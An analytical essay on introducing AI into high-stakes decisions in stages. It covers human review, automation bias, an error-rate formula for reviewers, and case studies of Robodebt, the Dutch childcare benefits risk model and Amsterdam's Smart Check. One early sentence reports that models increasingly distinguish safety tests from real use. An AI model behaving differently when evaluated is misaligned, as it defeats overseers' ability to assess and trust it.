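# Human Oversight and Institutional Checks in the Gradual Introduction of AI into High-Stakes Decisions

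## The case for introducing AI gradually and keeping people in the decision

Artificial intelligence now plays a part in many decisions about people, including whether a defendant waits for trial in jail, whether a child welfare worker visits a family, and who gets a benefit, a job interview or a repeat prescription. These decisions are high-stakes because they seriously affect a person's liberty, health, income, family or work. Some of the systems are simple. A risk score, for instance, is a number that estimates how likely an event is, such as a person missing a court date, and it may be based on only a few facts. Others are image classifiers or large language models.

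A common view is that AI should be introduced into high-stakes decisions gradually, with people reviewing its output and institutions able to stop it, rather than replacing human decision-makers all at once. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act puts part of this view into law by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems, which means roughly that a person monitors the system or reviews its outputs and has the power to intervene. One of several reasons supporters give is that such checks catch bias. That claim needs separate treatment because it could be wrong even if the rest of the case is right.

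### The argument

Put as premises and a conclusion, the general case runs like this:

1. Before an AI system goes into use, nobody knows its errors well.
2. Its errors repeat. A careless official affects one caseload, while a faulty model affects every case that passes through it.
3. Nobody can undo some of the resulting harm.
4. When authority sits in one system and no one is in a position to contradict it, mistakes are hard to correct.
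5. So an AI system's authority should grow only as evidence about it comes in, and its decisions should stay open to challenge.

The first premise has good support for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes consistent gaps between benchmark results and what AI agents reliably do in real tasks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the format of the test. Simple models, such as a risk score built on ten facts, can't recognise a test, but they also fail when they move from test data to real cases. Kwong,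 Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a hospital project where a change of image file format caused such a failure.

The second premise, that an AI system repeats its errors, is a stronger reason to monitor the system's results in bulk than to introduce it slowly. A repeated error does more damage, but it is also easier to find and can be fixed in one place, whereas no single change would correct the errors of two hundred officials.

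The case for going slowly depends mostly on the third premise, and economists have modeled how much delay it justifies. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a faster-improving new one that may turn out to be harmful. If it does, each sector that has switched has some probability η of being unable to switch back. Let μ be society's belief that a disaster is coming, and λ the rate at which one arrives if it is coming at all. Each stretch of time without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming, so μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds μλη multiplied by what it would lose by being stuck. Sectors with little potential for damage should therefore switch first, and dangerous ones later. If η were zero, this expected loss would be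 zero too, and every sector should switch as soon as the new technology was better than the old.

In that model, information arrives over time whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harm shows up only in real use and that wider use is more likely to reveal it. To illustrate, we can set the benefit in Gans's two-period model at 1 per period, the possible damage at 3, the chance that the damage is real at 30%, and the discount factor at 0.9. If adoption is reversible, the best first step is to adopt fully, since that settles whether there is harm and the planner can then stop if there is. If adoption is irreversible, gradual adoption is better, with a first step that covers about 59% of possible uses.

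Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both by use and by waiting, and assume that scaling up is irreversible. The firm in their model cares too little about the harm or stands to gain too much from success. The policy with the best worst-case guarantee is a cap on scale that changes with the evidence. The firm may scale up more slowly than the cap allows, and faces no penalty for reaching it. This is probably the formal model closest to the staged approach.

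These results apply only partly to a benefits office or a court. They treat reversibility as a property of the technology, but a court that stops using a risk score in an afternoon can't undo the month someone spent in jail partly because of it. They also leave out human reviewers and groups of people whom the technology might treat differently. They therefore give conditional support to widening AI's authority in steps, but no support to the idea that a person should look at each case.

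Delay also has a downside. If the AI is better than the officials it would assist, each month of waiting leaves people with worse decisions. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable.

The fourth premise is that once an agency lets go of the staff who used to make the decisions, it has nobody to hand the work back to, however clear the evidence against the system becomes.

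### The usual steps

Staged introduction means widening an AI system's authority in steps, with each step conditional on evidence from the one before. Most proposals are variations on four steps.

At first, the system processes real cases as they arrive, while people decide them as usual without seeing its output. Medical researchers call this a silent trial or shadow mode. Kwong and colleagues ran one at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, using a model that predicted from infants' ultrasounds which swollen kidneys would need surgery. On held-back data from the original set, the model scored 0.90 on a standard measure of ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On new patients it scored 0.50 and flagged every kidney as obstructed, but no child's care depended on its output. The main cause was a change in image format, from processed JPEG files to PNG files. Adjusting for shifts in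 the patients' ages and in which kidney was affected barely helped, but converting the new files raised the score to 0.85, and a retrained version reached 0.91 on a further set of patients.

A silent trial cannot show how people will behave once they see the AI's output. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes this point about pathologists' workload and reporting time, and it applies at least as strongly to bias that arises from the interaction between the AI and the person using it. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Nearly all reported technical performance, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians established about the patient on the spot.

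In the next step, the system makes a recommendation and a person decides. After that, the system decides and a person reviews every case. This seemingly small change shifts the default, so that the AI's output stands unless somebody acts against it. In the last step, sampled review, people look at only some of the cases.

Someone has to choose which decisions people review. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a specification for recording work that people and AI agents share, includes a sample policy. People review everything during a trial period. Afterwards, they still review every task marked as high or critical and every output in which the system's confidence is below 0.70. For other tasks, they spot-check outputs with confidence between 0.70 and 0.85, and sample or skip those above 0.85. Under this policy, people would review every high-stakes decision, however confident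 the system was.

Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) propose a medical version of this gradual approach in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, which was written partly from inside a health company. Their system at first only flags things, then makes recommendations with a person reviewing all outputs, and finally acts within narrow limits under supervision. They insist that autonomy must be justified by evidence, but they don't quantify how much evidence is enough for each level. Most writing on the subject is also vague on this point.

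Organisations should also be able to move a system back to an earlier stage. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI used to run computer systems, recommends returning a system to shadow mode when its inputs change or unsupported actions become more frequent. It is hard to tell whether organisations that make decisions about people do this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how health organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in routine practice.

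That gap matters because a pilot is worth running only if it can change what happens next. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models firms' adoption of AI, repeats an older caution that not every sequence of decisions contains a real option. A real option requires a credible right to stop, a limit on losses and a later decision that is still open. A pilot that an agency has already promised to extend does not meet these conditions.

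### Reviewing a case and checking a system

Oversight covers two different activities. In one, a reviewer sees the AI's output on a case and can accept or change it. Departing from the AI's recommendation is called an override. The other is an institutional check, a control outside the individual decision, such as prior approval, an audit, an appeal, a court or a regulator.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly divide oversight into three layers. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining performance across many patients and retrains the model, and a compliance officer can order the retraining. They note that fairness between groups belongs to longer-term monitoring, which covers many decisions together. This seriously limits what a reviewer can do about bias. Someone who handles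 forty mixed cases a week could be looking at a system that errs three times as often for one group, and every file might still look reasonable. To notice the disparity, the reviewer would have to keep a private tally and learn how the cases turned out.

Like the first review, an appeal concerns one case, but a different person hears it, and an institution can learn about the system from a run of successful appeals. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, cite the scholar Ben Green's proposal to make institutions, rather than individual overseers, the central safeguard.

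Review itself comes in two forms. With a human in the loop, a person acts on every case; with a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and steps in when needed. Kandikatla and Radeljić assign the first to medium and high risks and the second to low ones. They add a "human in command", who keeps ultimate authority over the system. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the loop altogether. Their complaint is that the phrase reassures people without telling them what the human can see, when that person can intervene, or whether intervening has any effect. (Data protection law has its own reason to care, since some of its protections apply only to solely automated decisions, those taken without meaningful human involvement.)

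Gaube and colleagues give a more usable list of what a reviewer needs. The relevant information must be available, and the reviewer must notice it and interpret it correctly. The reviewer then needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the time allowed. Productivity targets that reward quick acceptance can undermine these conditions, as can long stretches of passive monitoring, which people do badly. Giving reviewers responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates an illusion of control.

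### How bias gets in

Bias here means a systematic difference between groups in errors or outcomes that the purpose of the decision does not justify. For example, if a cancer screening programme recalls more older women than younger ones, the purpose of screening justifies the difference if older women have more cancer.

Bias can enter a model through its data. A model tends to make more mistakes about a group when it has few or poor records of that group's members. In the Toronto project, boys' kidneys outnumbered girls' by nearly four to one in the training set. Kwong and colleagues checked the final model by sex, side of the body, ultrasound machine and postal code, and found that it caught more than 90% of obstructed kidneys in each subgroup where they could measure this, including all of those in girls. But the last test set held only six obstructed kidneys from girls, so that result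 is weak evidence of how well the model works for them. Checks for data bias have the least statistical power in small groups, where such bias is most likely.

The recorded outcome a model is trained to predict can carry bias even when data are plentiful, because it is often a stand-in for what people care about. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery, which is a decision made by doctors and families. If surgeons had operated less readily on children from some neighbourhoods (there is no sign that they did), the model would have learned to give those children lower scores. It would still have looked accurate, because the test used the same stand-in.

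Human review may also fail to correct bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants anchored on a score that failed to improve the accuracy of their decisions and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, warns that a person overseeing a biased hiring algorithm may preserve or even worsen its bias.

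Part of the reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent scrutiny. It affects experts too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) summarises research in which people made more of these errors with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This complicates staged introduction, because the good record that justifies giving a system more authority also makes reviewers less likely to scrutinise its output.

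People also err in the opposite direction, and the same reviewer can make both errors in one day. Algorithm aversion is unwarranted distrust of a system's advice, even when there is evidence that the system does better than the person it advises. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice.

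### When review lowers the error rate

Whether a reviewer helps comes down to simple arithmetic. Suppose an AI errs at rate e. A reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share w of its correct outputs. The errors that remain are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Review therefore lowers the error rate only if ec > (1 − e)w. When the AI's error rate (e) is low, most of the outputs under review are already correct, so wrongly changing even a small share of them (w) can add more errors than the reviewer removes by fixing a sizable share of the AI's errors (c).

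In a hypothetical example, an AI errs in 5% of cases in one group and 15% in another.

| Group and reviewer | AI's error rate | c | w | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 5% | 0.4 | 0.05 | 7.75% |
| Second group, same care | 15% | 0.4 | 0.05 | 13.25% |
| Second group, less care | 15% | 0.2 | 0.10 | 20.5% |

If the reviewer is equally careful with both groups, the gap between their error rates narrows from 10 percentage points to 5.5, but the first group is worse off than with no review. Out of 1,000 of its cases, the AI gets 50 wrong; the reviewer corrects 20 of these but introduces errors in about 48 of the other 950. A narrower gap therefore doesn't show that review helped both groups. With these values of c and w, review reduces errors only where the AI errs in more than about 11% of cases. If the reviewer is less careful with the second group, that group's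 error rate rises above what the AI alone would have produced, and the gap widens to 12.75 points.

The formula covers both automation bias and aversion. If a reviewer accepts every output, c and w are both zero and the error rate stays at e. If a reviewer overrides outputs at random, whether right or wrong, c equals w, and the error rate rises whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical therefore helps only if they can tell good outputs from bad.

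Published rules for sending cases to people take the same form. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that when a reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's, review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the AI on the cases under review. A reviewer who is less accurate overall can therefore still help if they are more accurate on the hard cases they review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also accounts for money, requiring that review lower the error rate by more than the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error. A larger loss lowers this threshold, which is a fair argument for reviewing high-stakes decisions more heavily. The argument doesn't apply if the reviewer adds more errors than they remove.

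Laboratory studies can measure c and w because the researchers know the right answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a method in which people first answer alone, then see the AI's advice, and the researchers count how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice or give up a wrong one for right advice. An agency usually has only its override rate, which can mislead. In the illustration, the careful reviewer overrides the AI in 10.25% of the second group's cases and the careless one in 11.5%, so the careless reviewer would look more vigilant. To tell them apart, the agency would need to know which overrides were right. For some decisions it can't find out, because nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come to court.

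## Australia's Robodebt: automation with the human checks removed

A welfare debt is easier to check than a bail decision because payslips show what a person earned and when. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government largely stopped making that check. Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the government claimed debts from some 433,000 people using a calculation that had no basis in law. The scheme's central fault was a rule that spread a person's earnings evenly over a year or other period of employment. Unlike the risk model in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the scheme involved no machine learning, and for a while officials applied the rule with a calculator.

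### The old procedure and the new one

Australia's Department of Human Services paid benefits through its Centrelink program, while the Department of Social Services handled policy and legislation. Benefits depended on each fortnight's income, and recipients reported their own earnings. Human Services compared those reports with the annual figures that employers sent to the tax office. Glenn (2017), the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that this comparison found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk.

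In those investigations, a discrepancy was only a reason to ask questions. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and asked for payslips. If that wasn't enough, the officer used legal powers to get fortnightly payroll records from the employer, and only then worked out whether there was a debt. Guidelines allowed officers to spread annual earnings evenly only after they had tried every possible way to get the real figures.

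From 2015 the department stopped checking with employers and treated the tax office figure as enough to raise a debt unless the person disproved it. It expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, around 39 times the previous yearly number.

The department nominally introduced the scheme in stages. It ran a pilot with about 2,600 people in 2015, and from July that year its officers manually applied the new approach to 100,000 discrepancies. It put about 1,000 cases through the online system in July 2016 and began sending 20,000 notifications a week in September. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that nobody had properly evaluated the pilot or the manual phase before the full release.

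The pilot's measures could hardly have exposed the fault, because none of them separated true debts from false ones. The department recorded that 69.6% of reviews produced a debt, that the average debt was A$2,546, and that appeals were below the normal rate. One faint warning was that review officers had changed the result in seven of the eight appeals they had finished by the time of the pilot report. The sample was tiny and most of the corrections were slight, but they were a reason to check some of the debts against payslips. In April 2017 Glenn was still suggesting that the department test a sample.

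### Why averaging fails

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for 13 fortnights while on benefits. Averaging the year's earnings of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including those in which the person had no work. To calculate the resulting debt, assume a made-up benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

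| Fortnights | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings | Benefit paid | Benefit due on averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–13 | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None claimed | None claimed |
| 14–26 | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$600 | A$150 |

On these figures, the department would conclude that it had overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850, and it could add a 10% penalty of A$585. The person had reported every fortnight correctly and owed nothing. Averaging also understates what they earned while working, but this doesn't offset the false debt, because they claimed no benefit in those months.

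The annual total in this example is correct, so a person asked to confirm it probably would. Glenn investigated a complaint from a casual security guard who said he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. He confirmed the tax office figure online and received a debt of A$3,777.43. After he supplied more detail, the department reduced the debt to zero.

The system averaged income over the period of employment the employer reported. If the employer in the example had reported a job lasting 13 fortnights, the result would have been right. But employers only had to report the financial year, and many gave nothing more precise. Even exact dates wouldn't have helped someone whose shifts varied from week to week.

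Averaging works for people with steady pay, so its errors fell on casual workers, people moving in and out of jobs, and students. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. A student who works over the summer and studies for the rest of the year is close to the worst case. These uneven errors were a form of bias, even though the department applied the same formula to everybody. Averaging could also err in the recipient's favour, and the department told Glenn that it had not modelled how often averaging overstated or understated debts.

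### The person affected has to prove the error

Before 2015 officials had to establish that a debt existed, but under Robodebt recipients had to show that it didn't, without the officials' power to demand payroll records. When the scheme began, the department's website advised people to keep payslips for only six months, yet the reviews went back about five years. Some employers had closed by then, and others were unhelpful.

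Many former recipients had moved and never saw the letter. If nobody replied, the system averaged the earnings, raised any resulting debt and, at first, added the penalty automatically. The Royal Commission found that staff had deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online.

In effect, the recipient was now the only reviewer. In the department's earlier pilot, about 40% of people made contact after the first letter, and half of those went ahead with the tax office figure. If people with false debts behaved like the rest, only about one in five would have supplied different figures before a debt was raised. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

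### What each institution knew and did

The earliest check came in late 2014, before the scheme existed, when lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging income might not be consistent with legislation that required actual fortnightly income. A minute to ministers in February 2015 therefore said that the law would have to change. By early March, the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed, and it didn't mention averaging. The Royal Commission found that the proposal falsely described the method of assessing income as unchanged. The lawyers could advise but had no power to stop the proposal. They might have had that power under a system that required approval before use. Cabinet could have stopped the proposal, but its ministers were not shown the lawyers' advice.

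The Administrative Appeals Tribunal could overturn an agency's decision, but few people were able to use it because the debt notices didn't explain the calculation. Tribunal members still set aside a number of debts, ruling that averaging alone could not prove what a person had earned. Human Services disagreed with these rulings and should have referred them to Social Services, which could have considered an appeal to the tribunal's higher level. Instead, it followed the tribunal's direction in each case and kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so outsiders had little chance of seeing the pattern.

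One ruling did lead Social Services to seek legal advice. In 2018 a tribunal member relied on a law professor's article criticising averaging, and the department consulted the law firm Clayton Utz. In its draft advice that August, the firm said the practice was not permissible. The department never had the draft finalised and never acted on it.

The Ombudsman had investigated the scheme in early 2017 after a surge of complaints. Social Services first supplied a new in-house opinion that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. When pressed, it also handed over the 2014 advice, with the untrue explanation that the scheme's design had since changed. The Ombudsman's report left out the question of legal authority and called the debts accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS", the Department of Human Services. That qualification was important because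 DHS often had only a yearly earnings total for people who hadn't replied.

Glenn was also reassured that about 20% of the people contacted turned out to have no debt, much the same as under the old process. But this figure covers only people who gave an explanation, so it doesn't measure how many of those who didn't respond received a false debt. Under the old process, an officer would have written to the employer when someone didn't respond. The report did criticise the letters and recommend a more gradual rollout, and the department agreed to all eight of its recommendations. Ministers then cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

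The Ombudsman could recommend changes but not order them. The office raised the legal question again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded it not to mention the issue in its next report. In April 2019, seven months before the scheme ended, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) said he was pleased with the "significant progress" on the earlier recommendations.

The scheme ended only after two people sued in the Federal Court. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging could not establish the applicant's debt. Human Services recalculated her debt to nil, hoping to end the case, instead of arguing the point and obtaining a ruling. A court needs a live dispute, so an agency can often avoid a ruling by cancelling the debt. But the case also led the department to consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, who agreed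 in September that averaged income was not enough. The government then settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that averaged tax office data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019, shortly before that settlement became formal, the minister announced the end of debts raised on such data alone.

The Royal Commission began work in August 2022, too late to prevent any harm, but it made thousands of documents public, including many that the people suing the government had never seen. It concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. If so, ministers and officials kept the scheme going for almost three more years.

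### Refunds and settlements

The government expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. According to Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts. It collected about A$751 million of that from some 381,000 people. In 2020 it promised to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. A class action settlement approved in 2021 added about A$112 million.

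Drawing on the Royal Commission's documents, two members of the class applied to appeal that settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation, and Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

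Refunds could reverse only the financial harm. Under the settlement, most claimants who repaid money can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. Those who repaid nothing can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them, and people with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. The last individual payments are due by July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

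### What the Royal Commission recommended

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said people affected by these decisions should have a clear way to seek review and a plain-language explanation of how the process works, and that independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also suggested a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias.

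To address particular failures in Robodebt, the commission also recommended that Cabinet proposals include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, that departments have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations, and that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-level rulings on social security. It called for more face-to-face support for vulnerable people. None of its 57 recommendations would require a person to review every automated decision.

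The government has since replaced the tribunal, a change already planned when the commission reported. Compensation has clearly progressed. In September 2026 parliament passed a law to protect the new payments from tax and benefit income tests (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). It is less clear how much the handling of automated decisions has changed. After the 2025 agreement, a critic quoted in the Mansfield Courier said the government had yet to act on many of the recommendations. Robodebt was also not the last unlawful practice in the benefits system. In October 2026 the government invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation over unlawful suspensions of payments, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026).

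### Would human review have been enough?

The Royal Commission gave some support to the view that human review would have helped. In a passage quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, it wrote that the automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". Individual complaints also support this view. In one of Glenn's cases, a woman with three casual employers saw her debt fall from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21 once a specialist worked from her payslips. But staff also made mistakes. Another woman had uploaded bank statements and an employment contract showing that she had left a job partway through the year, and a compliance officer still decided that she had worked there all year. Her debt of A$5,874.53 later went to zero. The Ombudsman chose these complaints as illustrations, so they don't show how often officers helped.

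The manual phase of 2015–16 is better evidence because it kept people in the process while changing the rule. If someone didn't respond, or responded incompletely, an officer averaged the tax office figure by hand and raised the debt. People who replied were better off than they would be later, since they spoke to an officer who could listen to an explanation and enter the right data. For those who didn't reply, an officer's involvement made little difference. Similarly, after the online system failed, Human Services had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries, but the averaging continued until November 2019.

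Before 2015, people's main protection was the officer's obligation to look for fortnightly earnings and legal power to obtain them. Even a careful reviewer can't tell a false debt from a real one with only an annual total. Investigating 783,000 cases a year the old way would have taken roughly 39 times as many officer-hours, and the projected savings depended on not employing the extra officers. The realistic alternative was to review far fewer cases. That might have cost the government little, since the Royal Commission thought the about 20,000 files already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money owed.

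A lawful version could still have been largely automatic. Glenn was satisfied that the system could calculate a debt accurately once it had the right fortnightly figures. Software could have matched the data and sent the letters, but raised no debt until it had those figures. This would have prevented the false debts that averaging created, with far less human review than the old process required. Parliament could have made averaging legal, but the security guard would still have received a bill for money he didn't owe. Averaging was the main problem, and automation made it much worse by applying it to hundreds of thousands of people and leaving them to find the mistake.

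## Welfare fraud scoring in the Netherlands: a scandal and a later pilot

Robodebt took officials out of the process, but at the Dutch tax authority, officials decided every application that the risk model picked out. The authority still falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. A few years later, the city of Amsterdam tried a similar task with far more safeguards and abandoned the attempt after a short live pilot.

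### How the tax authority chose whom to check

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for formal childcare. The tax authority's benefits department, Toeslagen, pays it in advance and settles the exact amount later, so a mistake can grow into a large debt. The department began to focus more on fraud in 2011, and increased that focus after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

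In April 2013 the department began using a risk classification model for childcare and rent benefits, which the junior finance minister later described to parliament in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Staff gave the model thousands of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect, and it gave the most weight to the characteristics that best separated correct applications from incorrect ones. These included income, having a partner, the number of children and the distance from home to the childcare provider. Each month, before payment, the model scored new applications and changes from 0 to 1. More than 90% scored below 0.2. Officials reviewed as many of the highest-scoring ones as they had time for. Between 2014 and 2019 they reviewed about 79,000 people this way, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief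 van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022).

One characteristic was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. People with dual nationality counted as Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score, though never by enough on its own to trigger a review. The department included citizenship because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in its staff's experience, foreign applicants made more mistakes. The deputy national ombudsman questioned this in 2013 and, after hearing the department's explanation, concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory by design but could be in effect. The department kept using citizenship for another five years. The model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which shows roughly how long someone has lived in the country.

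### Why review didn't correct the selection

The department didn't tell reviewers an application's score or why the model had selected it. This kept them from deferring to the score, but it also kept them from objecting when an applicant's citizenship had contributed to the selection.

Reviewers checked each selected application against the legal requirements. They could find that a family had done nothing wrong, but they did not see the families the model had not selected. Suppose that one in ten applications in each of two groups contains the same small error, and that the model sends 20% of one group and 5% of the other for review, regardless of whether the applications contain the error. Even if the reviewers decide every case correctly under the rules, 2% of the first group will face consequences for the error, four times the 0.5% in the second group.

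Those consequences were severe. Until the end of 2019 the department applied the law so strictly that an official could stop and reclaim a family's benefit because some information was missing or the parents had not paid a small part of their own contribution. The department also lost documents parents had sent in, and then wrongly cut their benefit. Even a family with a faultless new application could wait months for its first payment.

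The reviewers' findings went back into the model as new examples. As the model received more correct applications from people without Dutch citizenship, citizenship gradually counted for less. The department removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. But the same process could also reinforce the model's selections, since each family that a strict reviewer faulted for a missing document became another example of an incorrect application.

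### What the investigations found

A tip in April 2017 prompted the data protection authority to investigate. That July the tax authority told the regulator that nationality was not a selection criterion. In April 2019 the head of Toeslagen admitted that its answers had been wrong or incomplete.

In July 2020 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, found that the department had used nationality unlawfully in three ways. It had kept data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants without needing it, used citizenship in the risk model, and used nationality when looking for organised fraud. The authority also judged the last two discriminatory. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, which the model did not measure. In 2021 the authority decided to fine the finance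 minister.

The department had already stopped running the model in November 2019 to free staff for a backlog of objections and complaints, and had formally retired it in July 2020 because it did not meet data protection requirements. Neither decision was based on a finding that the model was unfair.

In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), which concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The inquiry blamed lawmakers, ministers, the tax authority and the administrative courts, which had upheld the strict reading of the law for years. The government resigned the following month.

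The algorithm alone does not seem to explain the false accusations, although Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) attributes them to it. The department also ran fraud investigations into whole childcare agencies and their customers, and the model's scores were used in some of these. The model helped determine who came under scrutiny, but the strict rules turned a small mistake into a ruinous debt. With milder rules, the same biased selection would mostly have caused delays and extra paperwork, which would still have been unfair.

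### Compensation

About 69,500 parents applied for compensation by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publication service. Parents whom the government recognises as victims receive at least €30,000. In answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, the government put the average payment at about €40,400 and the total paid by the end of 2025 at over €1.7 billion. By then, it had finished nearly all its full assessments.

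Claims for further losses are progressing more slowly. The government wants to make an offer to everyone entitled to extra compensation by the end of 2027. Most parents choose to have a foundation called SGH assess their losses. It completes about 300 cases a month and would need to complete at least 675 for the 2027 goal to remain achievable, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague also held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, as Blik op nieuws reported in *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*.

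The finance ministry has also made errors in the compensation scheme. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing internal documents and seven people close to the assessments, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 or more each, they received at least €600 million, which the ministry won't ask them to repay. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, which delayed help for real victims.

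### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, caseworkers screened welfare applications and passed doubtful ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city wanted a model to take over the screening. Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organisation, tested the model with the city's help. According to its investigation, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted fewer welfare investigations, with a larger share ending in rejection. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than the caseworkers.

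Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about matters such as housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. It did not use nationality or gender, although the designers knew that other inputs could act as stand-ins for them. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what produced a score. It marked applications that scored above 0.56 as worth investigating.

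According to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's public register entry for the system, one employee then checked whether a flagged application really needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third, from another department, made the decision. The city trained staff against automation bias and assessed the system's effects on privacy and human rights. It also consulted its Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients. Members had serious doubts about the project but could only advise.

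The training data came from past investigations, so they could carry over the biases of caseworkers and investigators. The city conceded that staff had applied the label "investigation-worthy" subjectively. Cases with that label were also overrepresented, making up more than half of the training examples, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

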